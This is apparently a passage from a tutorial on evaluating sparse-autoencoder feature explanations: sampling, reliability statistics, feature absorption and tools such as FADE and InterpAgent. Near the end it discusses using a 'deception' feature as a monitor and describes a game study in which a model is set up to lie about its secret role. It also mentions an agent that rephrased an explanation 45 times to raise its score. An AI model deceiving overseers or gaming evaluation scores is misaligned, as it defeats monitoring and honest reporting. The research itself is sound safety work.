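Stratified sampling can give a much more precise estimate from the same number of readings. In the earlier example, the researcher read 200 of the 2,000 silent passages about dishonesty and estimated the lying label's false positive rate at 0.05% of all silent text, give or take 0.012 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 130,000 passages to be as precise.

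The other 99.8% of silent text still needs its own large random sample. If the researcher reads 6,000 of those passages and finds no false positives, the rate in that part of the text could still be 0.05%, which would double the total. Combining the two groups gives an upper limit of about 0.12%. A simple random sample of 6,200 passages would give about the same limit if it contained the expected three false positives. Stratifying therefore greatly improves the estimate, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of passages needed to establish a low upper limit.

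The guarantee requires fewer readings if the researcher can rule out some text entirely. Suppose a program finds that only 20% of silent passages mention a person, and that nobody could be lying in the rest. An overall limit of 0.05% then allows a rate of 0.25% among the passages with people, so 1,200 clean readings are enough instead of 6,000. The program needs checking too, because it might miss a person referred to only as "she".

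These calculations treat every passage as a separate piece of evidence. Passages from the same document often share an error. A spy novel might contribute 20 false positives, and a sample without that novel might contain none. If each document supplies $m$ passages and the correlation between errors in the same document is $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent passages. With 6,000 passages from 300 documents and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 900, which raises the upper limit from 0.05% to 0.33%. A clean result contains no errors from which to estimate the correlation, so the safest choice is to take one passage per document.

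Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, dealt with this problem in a study of medical search at the health company Doctolib. Their main collection has 244,600 texts cut from about 50,000 articles. They used at most two texts from any article, and they never tested an explanation on an article used to produce it.

### Thirty passages and five medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on embeddings of medical documents and search queries, so each feature has one value per text. In the SAE they studied most closely, 64 of 3,072 features are active on each text. MedGemma, a small medical language model, wrote a topic, a short description and keywords for each feature. The researchers gave it the five documents and five queries with the highest activation, plus two documents on which the feature was inactive.

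MedGemma also scored the explanations by estimating the chance that each feature was active on new texts. On the original collection, the average ROC area was 0.74 across 2,379 features. On five other medical collections, the averages were between 0.62 and 0.68, so the explanations kept some of their accuracy on unfamiliar text.

The researchers then randomly picked 30 of the 60 features with the highest interpretability scores. Five medical experts read the descriptions and 30 passages, 15 where the feature was active and 15 where it was inactive. They rated each passage from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Their average ratings classified 27 passages correctly, with three misses and no false positives. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92.

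This is good evidence that the best explanations contain real information. If the experts had been guessing, they would have had about a four in a million chance of getting at least 27 of the 30 passages right. But the error rates are very uncertain. The false positive rate could be as high as 18%. Sensitivity was 12 out of 15, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%, and the ROC area has a margin of error of about 0.1. Having five experts makes the rating of each passage more dependable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 30 passages.

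The passages were also fairly easy. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among the passage's 20 strongest, which excludes the weaker activity that explanations tend to predict less well. Silent passages didn't have to be near misses. Spectrum bias could therefore have raised both rates. The result applies only to clear cases for the top 60 features, and 0.92 can't be assumed for the other 2,319.

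### Repeating the whole procedure

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which passages the researcher tests, but not for the other choices in the procedure, such as the explainer model or the source of the text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich, measured how much these choices affect scores.

The researchers used two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They calculated four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a judge rates whether each passage contains the concept, and the score is the average precision of the feature's activations as a detector of it. Gemini Flash did all the judging. The researchers varied one choice at a time:

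- the corpus, or body of text: a general mixture called the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages from the 100 with the highest activation
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

They then asked whether each feature kept its score. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is

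$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}.$$

Suppose three features score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and each score changes by only 0.02 when the test is repeated. Nearly all the variance is between features, so the ICC is close to 1. If all three features have a true score of 0.6 and their measured scores differ only by chance, the ICC is close to 0. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 when repeated scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features do. The paper counts 0.75 as good and anything below 0.50 as poor.

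These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

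Rewording the explanation had little effect on simulation or detection scores, so the judge was responding mainly to the explanation's meaning. Sampling different passages or changing the corpus made every score unreliable. The paper calls detection the most stable score overall, but detection's intraclass correlation (ICC) across samples was still very low.

The second measure is top-*k* overlap. The researchers list the *k* best features from each of two runs and divide the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divide this by the overlap expected from random lists, about $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ features. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists overlap by about 2% on average. If two lists share four features, the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25%, about 12 times chance. Identical lists would score 49 times chance.

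Across draws, the top-ten overlap for simulation was 0.8 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. For detection it was 2.1 and 1.0, and for purity 1.7 and 2.2. So someone who used these scores to pick the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw would mostly have picked different ones from another. Fuzzing had a higher overlap, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance. When only the wording changed, detection's overlap was over 40 times chance on both models.

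### Why the scores moved

Changes in the explanations aren't the main cause of the instability. In all five draws, one Pythia feature was explained in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable just by comparing the explanations.

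Detection can be this steady and still have a low ICC because the features' scores were so close together. Each test had ten active and ten silent passages, so one changed answer moved a feature's score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features. Such a short test can't rank 250 features, even if their average score barely changes. Fuzzing may have a similar problem, since its averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance.

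Average simulation scores over 150 or more features should be almost the same in every random draw, but they were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two different models are very unlikely to show the same pattern by chance, and purity also rose and fell in a matching pattern on both. The most likely cause is something that all the features in a draw shared, such as a random seed, although the paper doesn't discuss this. The results for simulation and purity may therefore exaggerate the effect of choosing different passages.

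The paper's main conclusion is that the choices in the procedure matter more than the SAE design. It compared three designs and estimated how much of the variance came from each source. SAE design accounted for at most 3% of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% and the corpus for 38%. These figures come from the paper's full table, and its main text gives slightly different ones.

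This is a strong reason not to compare scores from papers that used different procedures. It is a weaker reason not to compare two SAEs within one study, because the researcher can use the same corpus, judge and settings for both and average over many features. The largest difference between SAE designs on Pythia was 0.15 in average simulation score, a small-to-medium effect. But the same two designs had almost identical fuzzing scores, so even a real difference on one score may not mean that one SAE is easier to interpret.

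A low ICC across corpora can also have a legitimate cause. One Pythia feature was described as responding to bacterial infections on the Pile and to computer viruses on GitHub code. It may respond to a broader idea of infection, in which case both descriptions are partly right. The researchers argue this can't explain all the instability, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

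Separating the two causes requires several draws from each corpus. If a feature's score changes by 0.3 between Wikipedia and code, and also by 0.3 between two draws from Wikipedia, there is no sign that the subject affects the score. If the two Wikipedia scores differ by only 0.05, the subject probably does affect it. This study repeated draws within only one corpus, so its data don't allow this comparison.

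A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a rule that ignores the explanation, such as one of Chen's, could give a feature the same high score every time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests only reliability. Its detection test compares the strongest activations with random text, so its scores could be stable and still fail to reveal that a label is much too broad.

### How many repeats are enough

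Averaging several runs makes a score more reliable. If one run has an ICC of $R$, the average of $K$ runs has an ICC of

$$\frac{KR}{1+(K-1)R}.$$

For detection across draws, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 runs on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. With 20 passages in each run, that is 280 and 800 passages per feature. These numbers are rough because the ICCs are uncertain. For simulation, the estimated ICC was below zero, so the formula gives no usable number of repeats.

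Each draw in this study also produced a new explanation, so an average over draws measures how well the method explains a feature. To check whether one particular explanation is accurate, a researcher should keep it fixed and test it on more passages.

The paper proposes a simpler stability check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation with different draws and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.50 or the top-*k* overlap is less than twice chance. Detection would fail the ICC threshold on both models. The check takes few resources and is worth running, but an ICC also depends on how different the features are, so it could be low for a set of features that all have excellent labels.

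### Picking the best features out of thousands

Unreliable scores also lead researchers to overstate accuracy when they select features by score. Suppose 10,000 labels each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each one on 20 passages. About 115 of them will get a perfect score by luck. If the researcher presents these as the best labels, their reported accuracy will be 100%, but their accuracy on new passages will be about 80%.

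Real features do differ in quality, so high scores are usually part merit and part luck. The ICC gives a rough idea of the proportions. If the average score is $\mu$ and a feature scores $x$, its expected score on a new run is

$$\mu + \text{ICC}\times(x-\mu).$$

On Pythia, detection scores averaged 0.62 across draws, with an ICC of 0.18, so a feature that scored 0.75 on one draw would score about 0.64 on the next, on average.

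Each feature in the medical study was tested on at most three active and three silent texts. With three of each, a judge that guessed would rank all the active texts above all the silent ones 5% of the time. Among 2,379 features, that would produce about 119 perfect scores, about twice as many as needed to fill the top 60. The experts' results show that the top 60 were not chosen by luck alone. The paper doesn't say whether the experts saw new passages or the ones used for ranking. If they saw the same ones, luck could also have raised the 0.92.

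The remedy is to retest the chosen features on passages that weren't used to choose them. This adds relatively few judgments, because only the chosen features need the longer test. For example, a researcher could rank 10,000 features on 20 passages each, then test the top 50 on 1,000 new passages each. The second test would add 50,000 judgments to the original 200,000.

The researcher must report the second result for all 50 features. Dropping the features that scored badly and averaging the rest would inflate the result again. The same applies to choosing the best of several explanations, prompts or cutoffs.

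### What to report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* ends with a checklist of five things to report: the corpus, how the activating examples were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and its version, and at least one measure of stability. Medicine has had a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, STARD, since 2003. The current main version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items.

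The table compares the short checklist with the items in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*.

| What a reader needs to know | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | STARD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | Yes | Yes |
| How the researcher chose them | Activating examples only | All cases |
| How many cases were planned, and why | No | Yes |
| Details of the test | Explainer only | Enough to repeat it |
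| Cutoffs, and whether they were set in advance | No | Yes |
| What the judge could see | No | Yes |
| What the negative cases were like | No | Yes |
| Missing or unclear results | No | Yes |
| The full table of right and wrong results | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | No | Yes |
| Number of repeated draws | Yes | No |
| Stability across repeats | Yes | Only if analysed |

The most serious gaps in the short checklist concern false positives. It omits the number and type of silent passages and the counts of each kind of error. It also omits the judge, even though the paper lists the choice of judge as a source of variation that it didn't study. A study of feature explanations needs both this checklist and STARD, because STARD covers all of these items but has none for repeating the explanation process. Diagnostic studies don't need one, since the definition of a disease stays the same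 from one blood test to the next.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items for medical AI. These cover how researchers handled their datasets, how they evaluated the AI system, and whether it is biased against some groups. The items on bias would apply to labels that work in English but fail in Serbian.

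A complete report can still describe a bad study, so medicine has a separate tool for judging the risk of bias. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the latest version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers begin by describing an ideal study of the question, then look for problems in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein* used the tool to assess studies of a test for brain infections, and rated a study's overall risk as high if the risk was high in any one area.

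QUADAS-3 assesses each estimate separately, whereas the previous version assessed the study as a whole. This suits feature explanations, because one paper may report a trustworthy sensitivity alongside a specificity based on 15 passages. The tool also separates bias from applicability, meaning whether the result is relevant to the reader's question. For example, the medical experts' ROC area of 0.92 applies fairly well to the 60 best features in that SAE, but poorly to a feature chosen because its label mentions a particular disease.

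## Finding whether the explanation, the feature or the judge is at fault

When a passage seems to fit a label but the feature doesn't fire, the label may be too broad, the judge may have misread the passage, or the feature may have a gap, where it fails to fire on some passages just like the ones that usually activate it. Each fault needs a different repair, and a precision of 61.5% doesn't show which one to make.

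*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Suppose a judge decides that three passages fit this label, but the feature doesn't activate on any of them. "He bought a leather belt" does fit, so the label is too broad. "He loosened his tie" doesn't fit, so the judge made a mistake. "She has two marathons under her belt" contains the expression that normally activates the feature, so the feature missed a case it should have detected.

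### Checking a single passage

If the passage came from a random sample, the judge is most likely at fault, because almost all the silent passages it flagged in the earlier example were false alarms. Among the 2,000 silent passages about dishonesty, the same judge would flag about 505, of which 475 would be real lies, so a false positive found among near misses is much more likely to be real.

A researcher can check a passage in this order:

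1. Ask a second reader whether the passage fits the label, without revealing the activation or the first judge's answer. If it doesn't fit, the judge was wrong.
2. Run the model on exactly the text the judge saw. The feature may have been active in a longer version, or just below the threshold.
3. Look for something that the active examples share and this passage lacks, then add it. If changing "He bought a leather belt" to "He has ten wins under his belt" activates the feature, the label was too broad.
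4. If nothing is missing, write more passages like the active examples. If the feature is silent on many of them, it has a gap.
5. Check whether another feature fires on the passages in the gap.

The third and fourth steps can be hard to separate. If the lying feature doesn't activate on any lie written in a letter, one researcher might call this a gap, while another might say the label should have been "someone is lying aloud". Researchers can test the narrower label on new passages. If it removes the false positives without adding misses, the wording was at fault. If no short phrase describes what the passages where the feature fails to activate have in common, it is more useful to treat them as a gap.

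### Testing a feature without its explanation

The best evidence about gaps comes from Tian and colleagues, whose test doesn't use an explanation. A language model writes new passages similar to a feature's active examples, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these passages that activate it.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. These features could still score high because the SAEBench interpretability test uses passages on which the feature fired and random text, with no search for passages on which it should have fired but didn't.

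The new passages may not have been similar enough. To check, the researchers showed human annotators several active examples of a feature and one extra passage, and asked how closely the extra passage matched the examples. They did this 102 times, only for features with high interpretability scores, and didn't tell the annotators where the extra passage came from.

| Source of the extra passage | Number | Result |
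|---|---|---|
| Written by the model, but didn't activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one passage "unrelated" |
| Real active example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This is good evidence that most of the failures were real gaps. The comparison is imprecise, because the 83% comes from only 24 real examples and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 95%. But even if the 21% of failed passages that weren't "indistinguishable" were all bad tests, removing them would raise a sensitivity of 0.50 only to about 0.56.

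Another possible cause of some of the lowest sensitivity scores is too little text before the word meant to activate the feature. About 30% of the new passages had five or fewer tokens before that word, and those passages failed more often. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite interpretability scores above 0.9, and the researchers think short openings may explain three of them.

The 6% applies only to fairly common features that need little context, because the filters described earlier removed rare features and those that often stopped firing on shortened text. A feature for lying might well have failed the second filter, since a reader often needs several sentences to recognise a lie.

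Gaps were more common in SAEs with more features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The difference remained after adjusting for how often features fire, and a set of smaller SAEs showed the same trend in all seven designs tested. The filters removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones, so the averages cover different fractions of each SAE. However, changing the second filter's cutoff didn't remove the trend.

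The study also found some features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most of these looked interpretable when the researchers read their examples, and they attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is one well-understood cause of gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption*, using pairs of concepts in which one, the child, always implies the other, the parent. For example, "the word short" implies "starts with S". Ideally, both features would fire on "short". In feature absorption, only the child's feature fires, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S.

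SAE training favours this because it penalises total activity. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's internal state on "short" is then $p + c$, and the SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

$$1\cdot p + 1\cdot c \quad \text{(total activity 2)}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{(total activity 1.41)}.$$

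Both are exact, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a lower penalty. The parent feature still fires on "snake" and "silver", so its strongest examples suggest that it covers every word starting with S. This arrangement works because "short" always starts with S. If a child concept sometimes appeared without its parent, the combined feature would add the parent's direction where it didn't belong.

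Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four artificial concepts. The SAE learned one clean feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present.

The researchers then found a real case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Its main "starts with S" feature had an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter. A separate feature did fire on "short", and setting it to zero hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from this feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore had the information, and the gap was only in how the SAE represented it.

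The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. Absorption could explain part of the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured, but nobody has worked out how much.

Zhang and Wang describe a related fault, feature sharding, in which two features add nearly the same direction to the model's internal state but fire in different contexts. The two features don't have to be parent and child. In one SAE, a feature fired 316 times on words such as "the" and another fired 57 times on possessives such as "whose", but they fired together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model raised the probability of the same next word. Among pairs of features with similar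 directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places.

Monitoring the features together remedies both faults. If the "lying" feature doesn't activate on forged letters because a "forgery" feature has absorbed them, a detector that responds to either feature would catch them. Rewording the "lying" feature's label would make the label more accurate but wouldn't help detect the forgeries.

### Sorting the faults of many features

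FADE is a set of four scores meant to show why a label and a feature don't match. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| Score | What it measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does | An imprecise or wrong label |
| Responsiveness | Whether real passages that fit the label activate the feature more than others do | A label that doesn't match the feature |
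| Purity | Average precision of the feature's activity as a detector of the concept | A feature that also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activity puts more of the concept into the model's output | A feature that doesn't affect the output as labeled |

The pattern across scores is more informative than any single score. The "belt" label has low Clarity but high Responsiveness and Purity. Text about belts rarely activates the feature, but nearly all the real passages that activate it mention a belt. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with this pattern and attribute it to labels that are close to the right concept but not precise enough.

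They also found that Clarity was lower in a wider SAE. With their own labels, it fell from 0.57 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.46 in one with about 65,000. With Neuronpedia's labels, it fell from 0.43 to 0.29. They suspect that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the features harder to describe. But gaps in the features would also lower Clarity, because even text written from a perfect label would sometimes fail to activate them. Running the test by Tian and colleagues on the same features would separate these causes. If text written from the examples activates a feature but text written from the label doesn't, the label is at fault.

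FADE also provides some evidence about judges by comparing other models' ratings with those of GPT-4o. The cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the label, 79% of clear matches and only 45% of partial matches. GPT-4o had rated about 243,000 passages as unrelated and 20,000 as clear matches, so GPT-4o mini disagreed on about 16,000 unrelated passages, nearly as many as all the clear matches. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because GPT-4o can be wrong too.

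Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put people back into the process. Their software shows an expert a feature's active passages, explanations from three language models and the scores for each explanation. The expert assigns the feature to one of five categories:

- well explained
- missed syntax, where the explanations leave out a pattern in the text itself, such as a shared prefix
- missed context, where they leave out a shared topic or tone
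- noisy activation, where the active passages have no coherent pattern
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". Each explanation looked right by itself, and the expert noticed the problem only by reading the two sets of passages together.

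Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned final categories to about 90 features by hand, and a classifier used those decisions to categorize the rest. In all three sessions, 45–51% of features were classed as well explained and 43–46% as noisy. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so better prompts for the explainer wouldn't fix them.

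That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The classifier categorized over 99% of the features, and its decisions had an average F1 across categories of only 0.23 to 0.29 against a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labeled with help from a language model. The experts' decisions had an average of 0.60 to 0.65 against the same set. The categories that experts assigned by hand do support the conclusion. Excluding splitting, 61 of the 81 failures they categorized were noisy activation, although the software had steered them towards difficult features.

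The comparison with automated scores is more convincing. Rules based only on scores correctly identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them well explained. Experts identified 67–87% in their sessions.

DECODE has no category for a feature that simply fails to fire on some of the text its explanation covers, because the experts read only passages on which the feature fires. A feature explained as firing on lies could therefore pass as well explained even if it fired on only half of them. One expert asked to be able to type in new text and see whether the feature responded, which would reveal such failures.

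### Rewriting explanations with counterexamples

If the wording is at fault, a language model can look for passages that contradict the explanation and use them to revise it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that does this in a loop. For each candidate explanation, InterpAgent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model being studied, and calculates seven scores. It then proposes a revision to improve the weakest scores.

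One feature was first labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions added that the text was in informal French. Omitting this kind of detail produces false positives, since most writing about troubleshooting isn't in French.

The overall results are much less persuasive. A revision beat the original for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original competed against four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's original labels won more often than expected by chance. A fair test would compare the final explanation with the original on new passages.

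*SAEExplainer* instead trains a model to write better explanations from the start. The model receives the feature's direction and proposes several explanations. Another language model writes passages from each one, and each explanation's score is the highest activation that any of its passages produces. Training then teaches the explainer to prefer high-scoring explanations to plausible ones that scored lower. For one feature, the explanation changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications", which produced no activating text, to a description of Royal Navy shipbuilding and commissioning, which produced activating text every time.

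On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the method scored 46% for producing activating text, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all six layers tested, its scores ranged from 27% to 58%. The remaining failures could come from the wording, from gaps in the features or from the model that wrote the passages.

Like other scores based on generated text, the training score doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. It can also be high because of one successful passage, even if the explanation is wrong about most of what it covers. InterpAgent's tests include passages that shouldn't activate the feature, so it is more likely to catch labels that are too broad, but it too should be checked for misses on real passages that activate the feature.

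### Whether explanations have reached a ceiling

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who checked the 50 explanations mentioned earlier by hand, also built an agent to repair them. They worked in SPAR, a mentored AI safety research programme. Of the 19 explanations that failed their check, seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The other seven described the input when the feature seemed to be more about predicting the next word. So only the first two groups, nine of the 50 explanations (18%), failed because they misdescribed which text activates the feature.

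The agent could write test passages, try to disprove its own explanations and change a feature's activity to see the effect on the output. On 27 features, it did no better than delphi's standard explanations, and explanations by human experts did much worse:

| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
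| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to a ceiling set by the SAE, because many features have no clean one-sentence description. Their evidence, which they call weak, is that the best score from any method averaged 92% for features whose activity was concentrated on one token and 77% for those whose activity was spread most widely.

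Their examples suggest more strongly that the judge is at fault. Delphi labeled one feature "the phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one. A judge that applied both correctly could give the human label a much lower score only if the test included many passages with "thus far" or "to date" where the feature was inactive, which would be unusual in random text. The human label also specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, which may have confused the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

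Two other results are evidence against a firm ceiling. A simple script beat both delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one, although some of that gain may have been luck. The agent also tried to raise the score instead of finding the truth. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times to try to gain two points, without testing anything new. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, while the method it matched cost a tiny fraction of that.

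The study therefore shows a limit in the scores more clearly than a limit in the explanations. It can't rule out a limit in the explanations, because it didn't measure gaps in the same 27 features. The post cites Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but they reported a sensitivity of 0.5 or less for 6% of features. A better test would have people judge all three sets of explanations on new passages, including near misses, and would measure each feature's sensitivity without using an explanation. If careful readers still scored 77% with the best available wording on features without gaps, a limit in the explanations would be much more likely.

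### Features with several meanings

One sentence can describe a feature with several meanings if it lists them. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a label to include unrelated topics, as long as it covers everything the feature responds to. For the hypothetical feature that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would be an accurate label.

When a feature has two meanings, a label that names only one of them causes misses, not false positives. False positives appear when the explainer covers both with one broader label, such as "famous names", which also includes thousands of names that don't activate the feature.

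Listing everything a feature responds to can make its label accurate without making the feature a good detector. Suppose 150 of the 200 passages that the label "someone is lying" misses describe card tricks. Changing the label to "someone is lying or performing a card trick" would raise its sensitivity from 80% to 95%. But if the feature were used to detect lying, 150 of every 1,000 alarms would still be about card tricks, and the feature's activity alone couldn't distinguish those from alarms about lying.

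InterpAgent reports several explanations when two or more have different meanings and similar scores. It did this for a feature whose leading candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Similar scores can also mean that the explanations are equally poor, so a researcher should write new passages for each meaning and check whether both sets activate the feature.

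It isn't clear how many features need such a list. Zhang and Wang gave a judge an explanation and three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the passages by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. An explanation that names only one of several meanings would do badly on this test, but so would a poor explanation of a feature with a single meaning.

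## What measured error rates allow in a safety claim

A safety team might use a feature labeled "deception" to make three arguments, each of which needs different measurements. The team might argue that a model is deceiving someone because the feature fired, that the model is honest because the feature did not fire, or that the feature controls deception because changing its activity changes what the model does.

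| Claim | What the team has to measure |
|---|---|
| The feature fired, so the model is deceiving | How often the feature fires when the model is honest, and how common deception is |
| The feature stayed silent, so the model is honest | How often the feature fires when the model deceives |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | How often the model deceives with the change, without it, and after similar changes to other features |

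From here on the feature is the detector, so sensitivity is the share of lies on which it fires.

### How much an alarm or a silence should change a suspicion

The likelihood ratio, which came up earlier for positive smear tests, also exists for negative results. It multiplies the odds of a lie, meaning the probability of a lie divided by the probability of no lie. A 10% suspicion is odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. The two ratios are

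$$\text{LR}_{\text{fired}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false positive rate}}, \qquad \text{LR}_{\text{silent}} = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

On the million passages of ordinary text, the lying feature has a sensitivity of 61.5% and a false positive rate of 0.02%. The table also shows what happens if the false positive rate is 5%, which is plausible for conversations about fraud or negotiation.

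| Result | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | 0.02% | About 3,000 | 0.1% | 75% |
| Fired | 5% | 12 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Silent | 0.02% | 0.385 | 10% | 4.1% |
| Silent | 5% | 0.405 | 10% | 4.3% |

An alarm on ordinary text is strong evidence of a lie, but in negotiations, where lies are harder to detect, the same alarm leaves the probability of a lie near 1%. A team that measured the false positive rate on random web text and then used the feature on negotiations would underestimate that rate by a factor of 250.

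In both settings, the feature's failure to fire is weak evidence of honesty. Improving the false positive rate would hardly help, because the strength of this evidence depends mainly on sensitivity. To lower the probability of a lie from 10% to 1%, the feature would need to catch at least 91% of lies, and to lower it to 0.1%, it would need to catch 99%.

When a feature repeatedly does not fire, the evidence accumulates only if its misses are unrelated. If they are, three checks in which it does not fire would lower a 10% suspicion of lying to 0.6%. But features tend to miss whole categories, such as lies in letters or, as the Serbian study suggests, text in a less common script. If the lying feature never fires on written lies, the fact that it doesn't fire on a hundred letters is no evidence that they are honest.

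For a claim about the model as a whole, imagine that a team monitors $n$ separate conversations, reviews every alarm correctly and finds no deception. The upper 95% limit on the rate of deception is then about

$$\frac{3}{n \times \text{sensitivity}}.$$

After 100,000 conversations, the limit is one in 20,000 with the lying feature's sensitivity and one in 3,300 with a sensitivity of 10%. The limit can't be calculated unless someone has measured the sensitivity.

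### Text about lying and a model that lies

These error rates are for detecting whether someone in a passage is lying. An auditor usually wants to know whether the model itself is lying, and the error rates for that must be measured separately.

The million passages are ordinary text that the model only reads, so it tells no lies in them. All 1,000 passages on which the feature fires therefore become false alarms, including the 800 with a real liar, and the false positive rate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. Sensitivity can't be calculated from a sample with no lies by the model. To measure it, a researcher needs runs in which the model lies and matching runs in which it tells the truth.

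*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) produced the lies with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players have secret roles and a hidden minority has good reason to lie. Here, the minority wins if its leader is elected president. The model receives an invented transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It is the minority's secret leader and the candidate for president, and two other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces this rule. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, and its answer to that question is enough to tell whether it lied.

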